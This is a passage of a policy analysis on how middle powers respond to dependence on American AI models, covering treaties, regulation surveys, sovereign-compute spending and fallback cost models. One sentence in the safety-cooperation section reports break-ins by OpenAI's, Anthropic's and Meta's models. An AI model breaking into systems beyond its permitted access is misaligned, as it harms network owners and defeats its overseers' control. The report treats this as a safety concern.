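Some proposals aim to ban certain kinds of AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN in September 2025, has more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Its supporters want a treaty with a clear list of prohibitions, checks that outsiders can audit and an independent body to oversee it. The call leaves governments to work out the details, which Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* calls the hard part.

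Governments could agree to prohibit AI that builds more capable AI without human involvement, which is the development that worried AISI. The United States and China would both have to agree, since they host the labs closest to building it. Each might accept if it feared losing control of its own systems more than coming second. Neither would want to stop alone, so each would also need to be able to check that the other was complying.

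Compliance would be difficult to check. Suppose a treaty banned training runs above 10^26 operations. By the estimate used earlier for Mistral's data centre, 13,800 modern chips could complete such a run in 12 weeks. At 2 kilowatts each, they would draw about 28 megawatts, or roughly half a percent of the capacity planned for the campus in Abu Dhabi. Inspectors could not detect that from a satellite image or an electricity bill, so they would have to go inside and see what the chips were doing. If training keeps becoming six times more efficient each year, the same model would need only 2,300 chips a year later, so the limit would have to keep falling.

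Middle powers could sign a treaty without the United States and China. By Epoch AI's estimate, all other countries together have only 18% of recent AI computing power, and American companies own some of that, so such a treaty would not stop the leading labs. But if the Gulf states joined, it could stop those labs from moving a banned project to a friendlier country. The UAE and Saudi Arabia would probably be the last to sign, because they would have to turn away business from the American companies whose goodwill they have worked hard to win.

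### Whether middle powers can bind the United States

Many people doubt that such agreements can work. Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a recent book on Google DeepMind, argues in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that regulation is urgent but Europe will have to follow America's lead. Anton Leicht doubts that Washington would accept a safety treaty. On this view, diplomats who spend 2027 on a compact are neglecting more useful work at home, such as preparing hospitals and power companies for AI-assisted attacks.

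Supporters of cooperation reply that the alternative has not worked well. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that it makes less and less sense for Britain to rely only on being close to the United States. In April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had already said that Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, but insisted that this would not weaken its relationship with Washington (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). William Hague, a former British foreign secretary, wants small groups of willing countries to build new networks alongside the existing institutions. He also wants middle powers to build power of their own, so he does not expect agreements to be enough (Hague, 2026).

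Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great. Governments in a crisis tend to use whatever text is ready. If AISI and its partners have already agreed on what an incident report should contain and what an inspector should see, a frightened US administration could adopt their work within weeks. This is another good reason to negotiate the technical details now, even with no prospect of an American signature, though it does little to justify spending a year on the wording of a declaration.

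Middle powers can also act as customers. The 30 or so countries behind the Finnish and Norwegian call could jointly refuse to buy untested models for public services, and they would not need American agreement to do so. This would have little effect on models that developers reserve for American customers or use only internally.

Binding rules for those models have to come from American law, such as the three proposals before Congress. Allied governments have no vote in Congress, but they can offer it tested standards and evidence from their own incidents. American senators may be more willing to copy a British reporting form than to accept a British treaty, and the effect on Anthropic and OpenAI would be much the same.

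## What the cases share and where they differ

The EU, Britain, Japan and the Gulf states all still buy American models and depend on American chips, and none has a public guarantee that it can keep using the models. They have responded in very different ways. The Gulf column in the table covers the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and its sums come from Woodward and Rogoyski.

| | EU | Britain | Japan | Gulf states |
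|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main dependence | American models, cloud services and chips | American models, and permission to test them | American models for cyber defence, and American chips | American chips, and the companies that run the data centres |
| Main response | Law on models sold in Europe, subsidies for computing power | Government testing before release | Guidelines, Japanese models for industry and as a fallback | Hosting American data centres, investing in American labs |
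| Money | About €10 billion of public money for gigafactories, most of it not yet firm | £1.1 billion hardware plan, £500 million for British AI companies, about £66 million a year for AISI | More than ¥1 trillion promised | UAE: about $148 billion reported since 2024. Saudi Arabia: over $100 billion planned |
| Access to American models beyond ordinary sales | Anthropic offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency | AISI can again test models before release | Banks had places in Anthropic's Mythos programme until June | None announced |
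| Binding safety duties on model developers | Testing, risk assessment, incident reports and security | None | Cooperation with the government, with no penalty | None at national level |

The money row is the least reliable because the UAE's $148 billion includes investments abroad that should earn a profit, whereas AISI's budget is all spending. The legal difference is much clearer because only the EU can fine a developer for failing to test a model.

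### Rules in twenty jurisdictions

The survey by Schwab and colleagues shows how unusual the EU is. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, Britain, Japan and the UAE but not Saudi Arabia. They kept the 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI (or a type of it, such as generative AI) or dealt with risks specific to it, such as loss of human control.

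They then split each document into provisions and coded who had to act, how firm the wording was and whether it was law. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded 382 provisions and 205 cases where a complete search found nothing. They used Anthropic's Claude Opus to help with about four-fifths of the records, but a researcher checked every one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the results for each country.

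Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while ten jurisdictions have none. Britain has 12 binding provisions, all in its online safety and policing acts, and none of them places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. None of Japan's 25 provisions is binding. Two of the UAE's 32 are, both in the data protection rules of Dubai's financial centre.

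Two of the twenty jurisdictions, the EU and South Korea, probably impose a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Schwab and colleagues' best-known finding, stated in their summary, is that only the EU does, but their detailed results also count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law. The two jurisdictions define their most powerful models differently. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules but outside South Korea's class of most powerful models.

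Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 allow self-assessment, while only 30 allow for an independent tester. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

The rules on reporting incidents are weaker still. Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU has a binding rule in force that requires model developers to report serious incidents. The survey leaves out the United States, where California also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. The survey also found 127 prohibitions, 90 of them on uses of AI and only 24 on what a model can do. One covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none covers offensive hacking, the capability behind the US order of June 2026. The survey excludes defence and national security rules, so it may have missed secret or military rules on hacking.

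The survey covers legal texts, not what companies do in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A bank in the UAE that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks its licence, although the guidance is not formally law. This kind of pressure works on companies that a government already supervises or buys from, but it would do much less to make Anthropic hand over an unreleased model. The researchers also based their categories partly on the EU AI Act, which helps the EU score well.

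### What sovereign AI money bought

By June 2026, CNAS had counted 184 government-backed projects that put substantial public money into domestic computing power, models or data, across 67 countries and the EU. About 59% are for infrastructure such as data centres, 32% for models and 9% for data. The ten largest spenders account for roughly 90% of the disclosed money, and the UAE and Japan alone for nearly two-thirds. These totals mix announced plans with money already spent, so they indicate ambition better than results.

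More than three-fifths of the projects have a disclosed foreign partner. Four-fifths of those projects, or about half of the total, involve an American company. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects. Abu Dhabi's $3.54 billion "sovereign AI cloud", for example, runs on Oracle's cloud technology and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips. It is meant to keep government data inside the emirate, but Oracle would still have to obey an American order.

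Japan's largest new project, Noetra, has a similar weakness. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings. Noetra has 44 investors and is developing models for robots and industry. Its first broad model is due around fiscal 2028 and its robotics model around 2030.

An American partner matters less when the project uses an open-weight model. Meta's Llama is a base for 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose a base model, and a government that has downloaded Llama can keep running it whatever the US government decides. CNAS's count of American partners therefore overstates the danger of a cut-off for these projects, but it fairly reflects the danger for projects that rely on an American cloud.

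Another 21 projects train models from scratch. One of the larger ones is A.X K1, built by a group led by South Korea's SK Telecom. The model has 519 billion parameters, uses 33 billion of them at a time, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. That implies roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The group bought its own Nvidia chips, and training took 73 days. A medium-sized country can evidently build a large model, but that is still far from matching Anthropic.

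The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August. That may mean governments are becoming more independent, or that they are disclosing less.

### What explains the differences

The EU could regulate because its market is large and few developers want to lose 450 million potential customers. But market size doesn't determine how strictly a government regulates. Japan has more than twice South Korea's population but chose guidelines, while South Korea passed binding duties. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted some of the most demanding bills in the survey, though none has passed. Schwab and colleagues wonder whether countries with stronger AI industries regulate less, but they don't have the evidence to settle it, and South Korea is an obvious exception.

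Alliance ties only partly explain which countries got access. Britain's relationship with Washington probably helped AISI regain access in October, but it did not win Britain an exemption in June. A month after that refusal, the UAE, which has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, got much easier access to American chips.

Capital and energy explain the Gulf's position better. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* attributes the Gulf states' early partnerships to geopolitical urgency, state money, centralised government and their appeal to American companies. Britain could not easily copy the Gulf's approach. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while the first two buildings on Abu Dhabi's campus are designed for 200 megawatts.

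Existing institutions probably best explain the form each response took. The EU already regulated products sold across its market, and Britain had a respected cyber security agency whose experts could help AISI. Japanese ministries were used to steering companies through guidance. Schwab and colleagues found 144 public bodies in the twenty jurisdictions with some role in governing general-purpose AI, and nearly four in five existed before they took on that role. A government can assign a new law to an existing regulator fairly quickly, but that regulator usually oversees banks or websites and has no authority over a laboratory in San Francisco.

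### Choices made before June 2026

The US order cannot have caused decisions made before it. Britain set up its testing body in 2023, and the EU AI Act entered into force in 2024. The EU announced its gigafactories in February 2025, and Japan's AI law, the UAE campus and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN all date from May 2025.

The spending figures also show that the surge in sovereign AI was well under way by June. According to CNAS, 143 of the 184 projects started before 2026, including 51 in the second half of 2025. Governments launched the other 41 in the first half of 2026, and most of that half had passed before the order. The index can't yet show whether the order added to the surge.

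Dependence may still have caused some of these earlier choices. Governments could have seen the risk without losing access to Claude, because the AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 had already threatened to limit some allies' computing power.

The clearest changes since June are in planning and diplomacy. Japan now wants its government AI platform to be able to switch models, and Britain and the Nordic countries have proposed international safety agreements. Budgets take longer to change, so larger effects may appear in 2027.

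A simple model suggests how much a cut-off might change a government's behaviour. Singh and Sengupta measure a country's openness to foreign AI, *O*, from 0 (isolation) to 1 (full participation). The benefits of openness grow more and more slowly, while the exposure to foreign suppliers grows in proportion. Solving their equations gives the best level of openness:

O = (1 − α)g / (λc) − 1/k

Here *α* is the weight a government puts on national control, *g* and *k* describe the benefits of openness, *c* is the exposure that openness brings, and *λ* is how much the government minds that exposure. Suppose the first term is 1 and 1/*k* is 0.2, so the best level is 0.8. If a cut-off doubled *λ*, the best level would fall to 0.3.

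These numbers are illustrative, but none of the four cases shows anything like that drop. Japan even plans to use more American AI for cyber defence. Governments may have already taken the risk into account, or they may want to change suppliers but have no better supplier to turn to. The second explanation fits cyber defence, where the best models are American.

### A costed mix of measures

Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can afford useful protection if they give up on training frontier models. The table gives their rough costs.

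| Measure | What it protects against | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic data centres that run open-weight or licensed models | Withdrawal of a foreign model | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Foreign access to sensitive data | Modest, mainly legal and administrative |
| Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Neglect by foreign developers | Less than $10 million per model |
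| Testing and skilled staff | Inability to judge or operate a model | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Training a single frontier model in late 2027 is projected to cost $1–3 billion. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs another $3–5 billion.

They advise organisations to use at least two suppliers, preferably from different home countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. For critical work, they recommend that organisations store the weights locally and regularly test their ability to switch. A US presidential memorandum from June 2026 similarly tells national security agencies to use diverse suppliers and keep operational control of their systems.

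The advice to use suppliers from different home countries is hard to put into practice. For frontier models it means using an American and a Chinese service, and a ministry that sent its documents to a Chinese company would replace one dependence with another. Keeping a local copy of a Chinese model avoids most of that problem, so this fallback is the more useful part of the advice.

Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to negotiate assurances like those used for energy and defence supplies, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if access fails. Small countries could share data centres to reduce the cost. Woodward and Rogoyski warn against neglecting basic cyber security, since AI-assisted attackers still mostly exploit unpatched software and weak passwords. They think a country with little money would almost certainly get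 more protection from spending on these basics than from training a model.

One objection to their argument is that dependence is not very dangerous, because export controls on AI will fail as controls on encryption did. They reply that controls can fail slowly, and a country locked out for months while AI is improving quickly would still suffer. The objection has become stronger for office work since they wrote, because Kimi K3.1 Pro now outscores Claude Fable 5 on a general index. It is weaker for cyber defence, where a delay of a few months could leave a bank unprepared.

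AI's hacking ability might also stop improving, which would make an older fallback good enough for longer. Woodward and Rogoyski think it unwise to plan on this, since the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. Results from the autumn support their view, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved a harder simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had never solved.

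Others say the June order was an exception. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works. The White House's approval of individual customers and its September request about AISI both suggest continuing control, though Washington has not repeated the worldwide cut-off. Because there has been only one such cut-off, any estimate of how often they will happen is largely a guess.

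### When a fallback pays for itself

A government can still work out how likely a cut-off would have to be to justify the expense. A fallback pays for itself if

p × d × L × s > yearly cost

where *p* is the yearly chance of a cut-off, *d* its length in days, *L* the daily loss without a fallback and *s* the share of that loss the fallback avoids. All the values here are illustrative. Take a 50% chance of a cut-off as long as June's 18 days, a loss of £20 million a day, and a fallback that avoids 60% of it:

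0.5 × 18 × £20 million × 0.6 = £108 million a year

Suppose the fallback needs $200 million of equipment that lasts four years, plus $50 million a year for power, staff and testing. It would cost $100 million a year, or about £75 million, so it would be worth buying. It would break even if the yearly chance of an 18-day cut-off were about 35%, or roughly one cut-off every three years.

A year-long cut-off is much less likely but would do far more damage. With a 2% chance each year, the expected saving is £88 million, which would justify the same fallback by itself. The break-even chance is 1.7%, but the daily loss would probably fall as people found other tools, so the real break-even chance would be somewhat higher.

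A domestic frontier model could in principle avoid the whole loss. Training one new model a year would cost $1 billion at the low end of Woodward and Rogoyski's range. A $4 billion cluster, with its cost spread over four years, would add $1 billion a year, for a total of $2 billion (about £1.5 billion) a year.

| | Fallback | Domestic frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of loss avoided | 60% | 100% |
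| Saving from the 18-day risk (50% a year) | £108 million | £180 million |
| Saving from the year-long risk (2% a year) | £88 million | £146 million |
| Total expected saving | £196 million | £326 million |
| Yearly cost | £75 million | £1.5 billion |

The frontier model saves £130 million more than the fallback but costs about £1.4 billion more. To justify the extra cost, the chance of a year-long cut-off would have to be about 46% every year. For a large bloc with a daily loss of £200 million, the extra saving would be £1.3 billion, which almost covers the extra cost. But frontier training costs keep rising, so even a bloc that could afford the first model might struggle to pay for the third.

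The sum omits several things that could change the answer:

- **Other suppliers.** In June most customers could still use older Claude models or switch to OpenAI, so the true daily loss was probably much smaller than in a complete cut-off.
- **Timing.** Washington might restrict models during a wave of cyberattacks, when losing them would hurt most and a fallback that is weak at finding software flaws would help least.
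- **Bargaining.** A country with a good fallback is harder to pressure. But Washington might also cut it off more readily, knowing that its hospitals would cope.
- **Everyday benefits.** A domestic data centre can protect private data and train local engineers even if no cut-off ever happens.
- **Safety.** A fallback with weak safeguards could cause accidents or help criminals, and the formula doesn't count that cost.

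### What dependence does to safety cooperation

Fear of a cut-off can draw attention away from the dangers of the models themselves. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* summarises a workshop on 17 June, five days after the order. It concludes that debates about sovereignty rarely deal with shared dangers such as cyberattacks, biological threats or rogue AI agents. Foreign reactions to the order focused mostly on an American "kill switch" and much less on what the model could do.

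The cases only partly fit this pattern. The EU's announcement of its joint model doesn't mention safety tests, and the known conditions on chips for the Gulf mostly concern who receives them. But Japan is expanding its testing institute along with its fallback models, and Burnham proposed his G20 safety principles after the cut-off. A government can worry about supply and safety at the same time if it has officials working on both.

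Domestic models also increase the number of developers that a safety agreement has to cover. The additional developers matter little for the newest dangers, because the from-scratch models in CNAS's index are far behind the frontier, but they matter more for dangers that are a year or two old. By the formula used for Mistral, a developer that spends a hundredth as much as the leaders on training is 18 to 22 months behind. Such a developer could match Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, between October 2027 and February 2028, around the time Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign his compact. An agreement among only the leading American and Chinese labs would then leave out companies whose models can attack a weakly defended network.

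Governments with a national AI company may also resist strict rules, as France did for Mistral in 2023, but they can at least regulate that company directly.

The conflict is sharper with open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw a dangerous one once it is published, yet a government that relies on stored copies needs someone to keep publishing newer ones. That government therefore has a reason to oppose limits on publication, even limits that would make its own banks safer.

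Companies are divided over open weights. On 24 July a group including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral published a statement defending them, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The group argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. The leading closed-model developers did not sign, and OpenAI and Anthropic were raising concerns about Chinese open-weight models in Washington that week. Both sides have a commercial interest in their position. A rule that delayed only the most dangerous releases would leave allies with a fallback for ordinary work and give defenders more time.

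The home government can also control what allies learn about a model's safety. When this happened to AISI in September, Britain could do little except lobby. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand information directly from developers, and other countries could benefit from that power. Schwab and colleagues describe a proposal for governments to keep databases of serious AI incidents and share them with the AI Office, which can then question the developer.

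Such sharing would also help investigators notice patterns. In August Meta reported an incident similar to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Comparing these incidents might reveal a common cause, if there is one. Schwab and colleagues found no body in the rules of any of the twenty jurisdictions that is responsible for combining reports from different developers.

Shared testing is the most promising form of cooperation in these cases. AISI and its American counterpart jointly assessed Kimi K3 in July, and they could publish the results because both had tested the same model. Outside testers can work across borders too. METR, an American organisation, has a contract to help the EU's AI Office assess the risk of losing control of AI. But evaluators complain that developers give them inconsistent access, often for days when they need weeks.

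Allies could do more joint work on open-weight models without asking Washington or a developer for permission. They would learn whether their methods agree and have results ready if a developer later let them test a closed model. They would still need access to frontier models, because the most dangerous behaviour may appear first in models that are still private.

Political pressure could make even this cooperation harder. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that would tell recipients they could not belong to both Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain group, and "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was China's new AI organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. But the wording is broad enough to worry allies who want to buy or test models together.

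Washington could instead offer allies reliable access in return for safety commitments, an idea discussed at the Stanford workshop. The participants saw serious obstacles. Many countries don't trust American promises, and those with nothing the United States wants would have little to bargain with. Threatening to withhold minerals or energy may also work only once, because the other side will then look for new suppliers. Joint testing would be an easier commitment for allies to offer, since AISI and a few other institutes already do this testing and American developers benefit when the institutes find a flaw.
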